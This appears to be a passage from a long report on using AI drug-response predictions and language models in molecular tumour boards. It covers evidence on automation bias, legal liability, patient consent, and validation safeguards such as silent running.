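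A board's recommendation is only advice, and patients often do not receive the recommended treatment. In the Belgian study, the national board recommended a treatment for 524 of the 756 patients with usable results (69%). Volders and colleagues could find out what happened to 454 patients, and only 104 of them (23%) received the recommended treatment. The main reasons patients did not receive it were the treating doctor's choice (27%), the lack of a trial within reasonable distance (21%) and the patient's rapid decline (12%). The reasons varied a lot between hospitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

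Most of the Belgian recommendations were for clinical trials, which are harder to arrange than a prescription. Other boards have done better:

- In *Molecular tumor board in advanced sarcoma*, 41 of 71 patients with a specific recommendation (58%) received the treatment. Of the other 30, 16 died before it could start.
- In *Molecular Tumor Boards in Malignant Melanoma*, which covers two German centres, doctors carried out 33.7% of recommendations. Early deaths and regulatory barriers were the most common obstacles.
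- In a survey of German brain tumour specialists, *Current landscape and challenges of neuro-oncological molecular tumor boards in Germany*, 54% of the 35 respondents said that fewer than half of their boards' recommendations were carried out.

A low rate of matched treatment isn't always a failure. Cobran points out that a patient may rightly stay on a standard treatment that is working, or have an alternative with better evidence. But some patients miss out unfairly. In one study of 425 patients with metastatic breast cancer, racial and ethnic groups had similar rates of targetable alterations, yet white patients were more likely to receive the matching drug, even after adjustment for insurance and distance.

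These figures matter for anyone judging a prediction model by how often doctors follow it. If oncologists set aside much of their expert colleagues' advice, overriding software 30 or 40% of the time would not show that they distrust it. An override rate near zero would be more worrying, because it would mean they question the software less than they question a tumour board.

### What oncologists and their professional bodies ask for

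The experts whom Nittas and colleagues interviewed expected doctors and algorithms to disagree at times, and many therefore wanted predictions to come with explanations. One thought it would be very difficult to convince a physician to accept a surprising prediction from a black box, but also thought that insisting on interpretable models would reduce accuracy. Another said that a program could produce a ranking but that human experts would always have to consider the personal side. Six wanted more education for everyone involved, including training for doctors on what to do when their judgement conflicts with a model's prediction.

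Nittas and colleagues knew of no guidance on how molecular tumour boards should handle predictions about drugs that might work, or on how doctors should explain such predictions to patients. They worried in particular about patients who had run out of standard treatments, because boards might use a model's prediction to justify what amounts to experimental care.

ESMO has since filled part of this gap. Its *Basic Requirements for AI-based Biomarkers in Oncology* (2025) sorts these tools by what they measure and asks for different evidence from each:

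- **Class A** tools automate the measurement of a known marker, such as counting stained cells. The developer has to show that they agree with the standard method.
- **Class B** tools estimate a known marker indirectly, for example microsatellite instability from an ordinary slide. They are mainly useful for deciding who should have the standard test.
- **Class C** tools provide new markers. C1 tools are prognostic and C2 tools are predictive, and ESMO asks for the strongest evidence for C2, ideally from randomised trials.

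Mrs Dunne's model is presented as class C2 but lacks the evidence that class requires. A board that used this classification would know to treat the 48% as a hypothesis, which could perhaps decide between otherwise equal options but should not outweigh a known side effect.

ESMO's *Guidance on the Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) covers programs that generate text. It distinguishes tools for patients, tools for professionals and tools that work in the background of a hospital's records. Under the guidance, tools for professionals need formal validation, openness about their limitations and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions. Background tools need testing before use and continuous monitoring, and clinicians should know when one is running. This matters for tumour boards because a program that summarises a patient's record could leave out a drop in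 white cells before anyone on the board sees the case.

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six principles for AI in 2024, covering transparency, informed stakeholders, equity and fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and human-centred use. ASCO wants patients and clinicians to know when AI plays a part in care, and it wants developers as well as doctors to be accountable. The principles are sensible but general. They don't specify how long a board should spend on a ranking, who should check it, or what to do when members disagree with it.

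### Language models that draft recommendations

Researchers are also testing whether language models can write a board's recommendation. Unlike the 48% in Mrs Dunne's ranking, a language model's recommendation comes with reasons and references, but these may be wrong.

*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025. In standard cases of breast and prostate cancer, models from the GPT-4 family agreed with boards up to 94% of the time. Agreement was lower for rare cancers and complex cases, which most need a board. Only two studies dealt with molecular tumour boards.

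Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, gave ChatGPT 20 real cases from a molecular board in Augsburg. ChatGPT proposed a median of three treatments per case, compared with one for the board, and relied more often on weak or laboratory evidence. It took 15 minutes, while the oncologists took 35.

ChatGPT's extra suggestions can be poorly supported. In one published answer, it suggested EGFR inhibitors such as cetuximab for a patient with stage III rectal cancer because of an EGFR mutation. The paper it cited in support is about a mutation that makes colorectal cancer resistant to cetuximab. The contradiction is clear from the paper's title, but a busy reader who saw only a reference number would miss it.

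More recent tests differ in what they count as a correct answer. In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five oncologists to rate plans without knowing who had written them. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) scored answers against checklists that an AI model had written from the real doctors' decisions. In *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to compare each model's conclusion with the real board's in 611 cases from board meetings posted on YouTube. Ashrafi and colleagues tested whether models could recognise good and bad recommendations in 500 invented cases.

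| Test | Most accurate language model | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | GatorOnco, built on Llama 3.1 | Oncologists' rating of correctness, out of 5 | 4.09, against 4.11 for oncologists' own plans |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with helper agents and a fact-checking step | Points on the checklist | 0.594 out of 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Match with the real board's conclusion, out of 5 | 2.78 |
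| Ashrafi and colleagues | GPT-4o, with a structured checklist | The label assigned to each case | 74% |

GatorOnco's result is the most impressive, and it concerns Mrs Dunne's type of cancer. But its test cases came from patients' initial visits to an oncologist, where guidelines cover most of the choices, so they provide little evidence about a patient who has already had two treatments. The doctors who rated the plans also worked at the University of Florida, whose records Lyu and colleagues used to train the model, so the ratings may partly reflect a shared local style.

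The low score in OpenTumorBoard is also hard to interpret. Each model had to match the conclusion of one real board, and a different board might not have matched it either. Li and colleagues have not yet compared the AI judge's scores with those of clinicians. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* shows how much the choice of measure matters. Across 242 gynaecological cancer cases, ChatGPT-5's agreement with the board was only fair (a kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet raters who did not know the source scored the model's recommendations at about 90% on average and the board's at about 94%, so many of the differences must have been acceptable alternatives. More seriously, the model gave fully consistent answers to repeated questions in only 37% of cases.

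Models have improved quickly. In *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, GPT-4 proposed the same treatment as the tumour board for as few as 45% of liver cancer patients, while the later model o3 reached 84%. Access to tools can also help. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes a test by Ferber and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone identified 30% of the treatments and other steps that experts expected in 20 invented cases. With image-analysis programs and medical search tools, it identified 87%. The newest models would probably score higher on most of these tests.

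A board would often need to look for the remaining errors. Ashrafi and colleagues included 60 cases in which the drug suited the mutation but the patient's frailty or earlier treatment called for a doctor's review. Fruquintinib for Mrs Dunne is a similar case. Every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mislabelled at least 83% of the 60 cases, either approving the drug outright or rejecting it as unsupported. The researchers' own rule-based program got 93% right, but they had designed its rules and the test cases around the same definitions. In *When AI joins the table*, a model assumed that a sarcoma patient had already had surgery and recommended radiotherapy to follow it. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that models tended to recommend more tests and more aggressive treatment than the real boards did.

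Checking such answers takes far longer than producing them. An oncologist working with de Almeida and colleagues verified every claim in ten recommendations by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was among the best performers, and found 75 errors. These included 15 incorrect recommendations, 12 missing ones and two references to documents that don't exist. Checking took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per case. No board has that much time for each patient, so it would check a few claims and trust the rest.

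In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, one hospital's board discussed 17 patients as usual and saw the advice of two locally run models only after it had decided, so the models could not influence its first opinion. In one case, the board noticed from the advice that nobody had done a follow-up examination, and it changed its recommendation. This was a modest benefit in a very small study.

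### Following or overriding the software

If the treatment harmed Mrs Dunne and she sued, a court would decide whether her oncologist had met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent oncologist would have done in the same circumstances. Because the oncologist wrote the prescription, a recommendation from the software or the board is not a complete defence. The hospital may also be liable for its staff's mistakes or for introducing the software carelessly.

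Under US law, as Price, Gerke and Cohen explain in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a doctor is generally liable only if she departs from standard care and the patient is injured as a result. She may therefore be liable if she follows software that wrongly recommends an unusual treatment. A patient who does worse because she gave the usual treatment is unlikely to win a case, even if the software correctly recommended an unusual one. This encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which removes much of its potential benefit. That could change if using such software became part of standard care.

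In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four accounts of a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. The advice was either standard or unusual, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every account. When the advice was standard, participants judged doctors who accepted it more favourably than those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave standard care. They seemed to treat following the software as reasonable in itself, and jurors may do the same.

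A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the radiologist had made the same mistake without using AI. The AI's finding was evidence that the mistake could have been avoided.

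Participants in both experiments read short accounts on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so the effects could be smaller in court. But doctors can feel pressure to follow the software without ever losing a case. An oncologist knows that if she overrides a ranking and the patient does badly, the record will show that she ignored a warning. If she follows the ranking, she can cite it in her defence, which gives her a reason to follow it even when her own judgement is better.

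All three of Mrs Dunne's options are standard, so her oncologist would not depart from standard care merely by following or overriding the ranking. The main legal risk would come from following it without checking Mrs Dunne's blood pressure, which would leave the oncologist in a weak position. The board's written reasons would help her whether she followed the ranking or overrode it, because they show that she considered the relevant facts.

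### When the developer is liable

In the EU, a patient may also have a claim against the developer. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software and AI systems, wherever they run, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software counted as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the developer was careless.

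Mrs Dunne would find those last points hard to prove. An estimate of 48% allows for failure in about half of such patients, so the growth of her cancer within four months on fruquintinib would not show that the model was defective. She would need evidence about many patients, for example that the model's estimates were consistently too high for people who had already had two treatments. She would also have to show that another drug would probably have spared her the harm.

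The directive makes this somewhat easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its validation data. The court must presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The AI Act's Article 14 duties on human oversight don't yet apply to medical devices, so for now only a breach of device law would count. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely.

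Under the directive, a developer whose defective ranking contributed to a patient's harm also remains fully liable to the patient even if a careless oncologist contributed too, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A label telling doctors to use their own judgement would therefore not protect a developer whose product was unsafe. Claims against doctors and hospitals for carelessness still depend on each country's law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on AI and fault.

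### What Mrs Dunne should be told

The law on consent mostly concerns the treatment, not how the doctor chose it. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in Montgomery, UK doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. US states differ on whether to judge disclosure by what doctors usually say or by what a reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen argued in *Informed Consent and Medical AI* (2020) that existing US doctrine probably doesn't require doctors to mention AI in most cases. Texas now requires them to by statute, and ASCO's principles favour disclosure everywhere.

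Mrs Dunne might reasonably want to know that unproven advice from software could have changed the choice of her drug, and she can't ask about the software's ranking unless someone tells her it exists. Doctors don't list every blood test, guideline and colleague's opinion behind a recommendation, and a patient with advanced cancer already has a lot to take in. Those are fair reasons not to make much of the ranking, but they are weaker in a case like hers.

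If the oncologist tells her that she has a 48% chance, she may take it as a fact about her own future, although nobody has shown that the estimate is accurate for patients like her. She may also mistake it for her chance of survival or cure. It would be more honest to explain that a computer model ranked fruquintinib above the other two drugs, that no study has shown whether following the model's ranking helps patients, and that the board chose fruquintinib mainly because of her blood counts and her wish to avoid infusions. The oncologist should also tell her how the drug is likely to affect her blood pressure, how much time it typically adds, and that she can choose regorafenib or no further cancer treatment instead.

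## How well clinicians detect wrong predictions

Mrs Dunne's board agreed with the model's first choice after twenty minutes of discussion, so the review did not change her drug. Review improves on a model only when doctors replace a wrong recommendation with a better one, and it does harm when they replace a right recommendation with a worse one.

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance, and the FDA cites it when restricting software for urgent decisions.

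### When review improves on the model

Suppose a recommendation counts as right if no other available drug would have served the patient better. Five numbers then determine whether review helps:

- **e** is the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong.
- **d** is the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation.
- **f** is the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one.
- **q1** is the chance that the replacement is right when the model was wrong.
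- **q2** is the chance that the replacement is right when the model was right too, which can happen if two drugs would have worked equally well.

Compared with always following the model, review changes the share of patients who get a right recommendation by:

net gain = e·d·q1 − (1 − e)·f·(1 − q2)

The table uses invented figures, with e = 0.3, f = 0.1, q1 = 0.4 and q2 = 0.5.

| Among 1,000 patients | Board rejects half of wrong advice (d = 0.5) | Board rejects a fifth (d = 0.2) |
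|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the model | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations the board rejects | 150 | 60 |
| Patients who get a right drug as a result | 60 | 24 |
| Patients who lose a right drug because the board rejected it | 35 | 35 |
| Net change | +25 (2.5 percentage points) | −11 (−1.1 percentage points) |

With these figures, the board has to reject about 29% of the wrong recommendations to break even. In the lung cancer experiment by Prelaj and colleagues, the specialists rejected 28% of the model's wrong suggestions and the non-specialists 36%. Their task was easier than the board's because they were predicting a yes-or-no outcome, so rejecting a wrong answer left only the right one. A board that correctly rejects fruquintinib can still pick the worse of the two remaining drugs.

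Review is harder to justify when the model is more accurate. If only 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the board that rejects half of them would help 20 patients and harm 45. The board would be as careful as before, but it would see fewer wrong recommendations and have more chances to reject correct ones.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. Noticing one dangerous drop in white cells may matter more than catching several swaps between similar drugs. It also compares a doctor's review of the model's predictions with the model alone, not with doctors working without a model. Many experiments report only one of these comparisons.

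### Experiments with wrong advice

Most of the evidence comes from diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer and can see what happens when the software is wrong. In an early example, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020), pathologists classified 76% of the more difficult slides correctly on their own. With the software's help, they were correct 95% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. On easier slides, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. Part of the drop may be due to the slides themselves, since slides that a model misclassifies can be hard for people too.

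In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed these grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of results below come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the last column applies the formula to those 40 mammograms.

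| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Net gain over always following the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −8 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | +1 point |

Only the most experienced group did better than someone who copied every suggestion would have, and only slightly. All three groups also gave the wrong grade to nearly a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. In the less experienced groups, these mistakes outnumbered the wrong suggestions they corrected.

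The experiment probably overstates how much damage wrong advice does. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the results with readings made without AI. Correct suggestions may have made the scores in the first column higher than the radiologists would have achieved alone. A real product might also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

Later experiments suggest how the errors arise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear, readers looked less at the cancer, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false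 alarms, the share of harmless findings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers showed no such effect. In the lung cancer experiment, however, experience did not protect the specialists.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a larger group in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

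Doctors trained in AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

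Doctors who received flawed recommendations in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors who received unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the scores on them by about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so some of the doctors with flawed advice may never have read it.

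### Pathologists reading tumour samples

Wrong advice can affect Mrs Dunne's case before the board meets. The pathologist who checks her biopsy before sequencing has to estimate what share of its cells are tumour cells. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images of breast and colorectal cancer. The experts worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI model that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

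The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the model. But in 7% of the assisted readings, an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold for direct DNA sequencing to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong prediction. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in other medical fields that found rates of 6% to 11%.

This measure is more informative than the share of wrong suggestions that doctors follow, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have held the same view already. It also misses smaller shifts, so Rosbach and colleagues estimated how far the experts moved towards the model:

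weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means she adopted it. In a separate statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. If a pathologist's first estimate for Mrs Dunne were 20% and the AI's were 40%, weighting them equally would give 30%. The laboratory would then sequence the sample, although it might contain too little tumour.

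Time limits did not make experts more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the model. More experienced experts relied on it less, and those who felt more confident when using AI relied on it more. A board member's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has checked the model's ranking.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists each read 115 throat biopsy slides, once with AI and once without. They identified 88.8% of invasive cancers with AI and 82.7% without it, a difference of about 19 in 312 chances to find one.

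The software was worth using in this study, but the pathologists still missed a cancer 35 times when using it. In 19 of these readings, the model was wrong too. All 19 involved the same six slides, and the software had marked all of those predictions as low-confidence. On four of these slides, pathologists had recognised the cancer when they worked without AI. Less experienced readers most needed the warnings, but they tended to accept even badly wrong predictions, such as a benign label for a cancer, despite the low confidence score beside them.

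### Why a drug-response score is harder to check

A pathologist who doubts a prediction can look at the slide again, but few oncologists could check Mrs Dunne's gene-based prediction of 48% by eye. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify.

The outcome also comes too late to correct the decision. The board will not know for four months whether fruquintinib controlled Mrs Dunne's cancer, and it will never know how she would have done on regorafenib. If the cancer grows, fruquintinib may have been the wrong choice, or all three drugs may have been bound to fail.

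Clinicians learn slowly from experience under these conditions. Suppose the model gives each of 30 patients a 48% chance of having their cancer controlled, when the true chance is 35%. The model's prediction implies about 14 successes, but the expected number is 10 or 11. Even if the 48% figure were accurate, there would be 11 or fewer successes about one time in seven, so a board that treated all 30 patients could not be confident that the predictions were wrong.

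In the experiment closest to drug selection, doctors failed to learn that an AI system's labels were meaningless, even with no delay in feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians that the system had classified patients with an invented disease as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. Each physician decided whether to treat each of 60 patients and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

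| | Experiment 1: moderately effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated, "high" / "low" sensitivity | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average rating of the drug out of 100, "high" / "low" | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients with the "low" label. In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in patients with the "high" label. They made this second mistake partly because they gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "high" patients, so they saw the outcomes of only about seven who didn't take it. Oncologists treating advanced cancer have the same difficulty, since they rarely see what happens to similar patients who go untreated.

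Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable for the physicians to defer to the labels. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nothing in the instructions indicated whether anyone had validated the system. Many were general practitioners rather than specialists in a relevant field. Mrs Dunne's oncologist has much more information about her, but little of it helps show whether the gene-based score is accurate.

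Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied cancer treatment decisions about radiation rather than drugs. Radiation oncologists and trainees reviewed past patients' cases at a point partway through treatment and chose the remaining dose. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choice. Nine of them assessed eight lung cancer patients, and eight assessed nine liver cancer patients.

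Evaluators changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions, mostly towards the dose the AI recommended. Two of the nine lung evaluators changed nothing. One pointed out that high-quality trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, and this kind of outside knowledge makes review worthwhile. The other kept every original decision despite giving all the AI's recommendations the highest possible trust rating.

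In a study by Niraula and colleagues, evaluators agreed with each other more when they used AI, but the study could not determine whether their decisions improved. Each patient had received only one dose, so the correct dose was unknown. The researchers scored the changes in decisions using the software's own estimates of tumour control and side effects, which cannot show whether the software was wrong. They report no evidence of over-reliance, but it would have been hard to detect without knowing the correct dose.

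### Whether explanations help

Explanations of a model's predictions have done little to help doctors catch errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not offset the harm from the biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

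*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. Many explanations show only which factors influenced the model, so a reader needs independent knowledge to judge whether those factors should have mattered. A list of the genes behind Mrs Dunne's 48% prediction would be little use to an oncologist who doesn't know how those genes affect the response to fruquintinib. A statement that the model ignores blood pressure would help that oncologist more.

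Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on generative AI and found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. That comparison was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also measured overall performance, which can rise when people accept more correct advice, even if they catch no more wrong advice.

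### When doctors reject good advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring software that is right. In the throat biopsy study, pathologists downgraded 15 cancers to a precancerous condition although the model had correctly identified them, usually with high confidence. Pathologists and the model both missed another 19 cancers. Across all the slides, pathologists disagreed with the model in 32% of readings, but only about three in ten of those disagreements corrected a model error.

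Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar problem in a randomised trial of 50 US doctors. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources to diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources, so the doctors with access to it could have given better answers than they did. The model's advantage might be smaller on a ward, because in written cases someone has already gathered the relevant facts.

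Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same doctor can show both this aversion and the opposite error seen in the mammography results. She may reject advice when she feels confident and accept it when she doesn't, and her confidence may not match her accuracy in either case.

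Telling doctors to be more sceptical is therefore not enough, because general scepticism raises both d and f in the formula. Review improves only if doctors get better at telling right advice from wrong. If Mrs Dunne's board doubled its rejections of wrong advice from 20% to 40%, but also those of right advice from 10% to 20%, its loss would grow from 1.1 to 2.2 points.

### How people and AI perform together

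Two meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the earlier one. Both measure differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations, with 0.2 usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
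| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly without generative AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen at a particular hospital.

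In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

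Nobody knows which of these patterns applies to Mrs Dunne's board, because no study has compared its choices with the model's. If the model were clearly better at choosing drugs, the board's review would probably make decisions worse on average. If the model did no better than a drug average, as in many of the laboratory tests, considering its predictions at all might make the board's decisions worse.

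The board also has facts about Mrs Dunne that the model lacks. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same question. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the argument that doctors should concentrate on what a score leaves out.

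As a model improves, it makes fewer errors, but its users may become less likely to notice those that remain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### What nobody has measured in drug selection

No published experiment appears to have given oncologists or a molecular tumour board a mixture of right and wrong drug-response predictions for real cancers and counted how many of each they rejected, so the values of d, f, q1 and q2 for Mrs Dunne's board are unknown. The value of e is also unknown, because nobody has tested the model's ranking in patients like her.

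The diagnostic experiments may not show how well tumor boards detect wrong predictions. They mostly tested people working alone, whereas a board discusses each case. A colleague might spot an error that everyone else missed, or the most senior member might endorse the model's drug ranking and discourage others from questioning it. Participants may also take less care than doctors with real patients, or more, because they know researchers are watching.

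A single value of d would be misleading because some errors are much easier to see than others. A board with enough time could notice that the top-ranked drug is dangerous given the patient's medical history, or that the developer never tested the model on people who had already had two treatments, but it could not notice a reversed label in the training data, as the Duke trials showed. If half of a model's errors were visible, and the board caught 80% of those and none of the others, d would be 0.4. With the other invented figures unchanged, review would gain 1.3 percentage points, all from errors that the board could find without understanding the score.

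## Safeguards that developers and hospitals build around predictions

A tumour board will miss some of a model's errors, however long it discusses a case. Developers and hospitals can catch some of these errors before the board meets and find others later by comparing predictions with outcomes. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on drug-response predictions, so most of the evidence comes from models that read slides and scans.

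### Local validation

In local validation, a hospital runs the finished model on its own past patients and compares the predictions with what happened. This guards against a model that works only on the patients, samples or equipment of the hospitals that built it. Regulatory authorisation does not replace this check. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study that found only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

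EAGLE and DeepGEM are two models that estimate from a pathology slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation. Both had scored about 0.85 on patients from outside hospitals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both models on 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. EAGLE scored 0.83, but DeepGEM scored 0.68. The researchers had first reproduced the published results on a public dataset, so they probably ran the software correctly.

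EAGLE also performed worse in some groups than its overall score suggests. It scored 0.68 in Asian patients and 0.66 on samples from the pleura, the lining of the lungs. DeepGEM's developers trained it on Chinese patients, but it scored 0.52, about chance, in the Asian patients in Boston. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model suits its patients just because it was trained on people of similar ancestry.

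Local validation can fail because the patient groups that matter are small. The Boston dataset was large, but it included only about 95 Asian patients, and the margin of error for EAGLE's score in this group extended from 0.55 to 0.78. Mrs Dunne's hospital would have a harder time, because it would need past patients who had taken each of the three drugs after two earlier treatments and whose tumours it had sequenced in the way the model requires.

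### Silent running

The next step is silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode. The model makes predictions for new patients as they arrive, and the hospital records them without showing them to clinicians. This exposes faults that tests on archived data can miss, and bad predictions cannot harm patients because clinicians don't see them.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was blocked, and to a change in image format. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent predictions.

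EAGLE did better at its first attempt, scoring 0.89 on 197 samples from primary lung tumours in the silent trial reported in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The team ran it for four months at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where they had developed it. They could check each prediction quickly because sequencing gave the true answer after a median of 18 days.

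A drug-response model takes much longer to check, because each of Mrs Dunne's estimates needs four months of follow-up and a small group of patients can't show whether an estimate of 48% is accurate. Silent running at one hospital would therefore mostly find technical faults, such as missing files, results that arrive after the board has met, or gene-activity values on the wrong scale.

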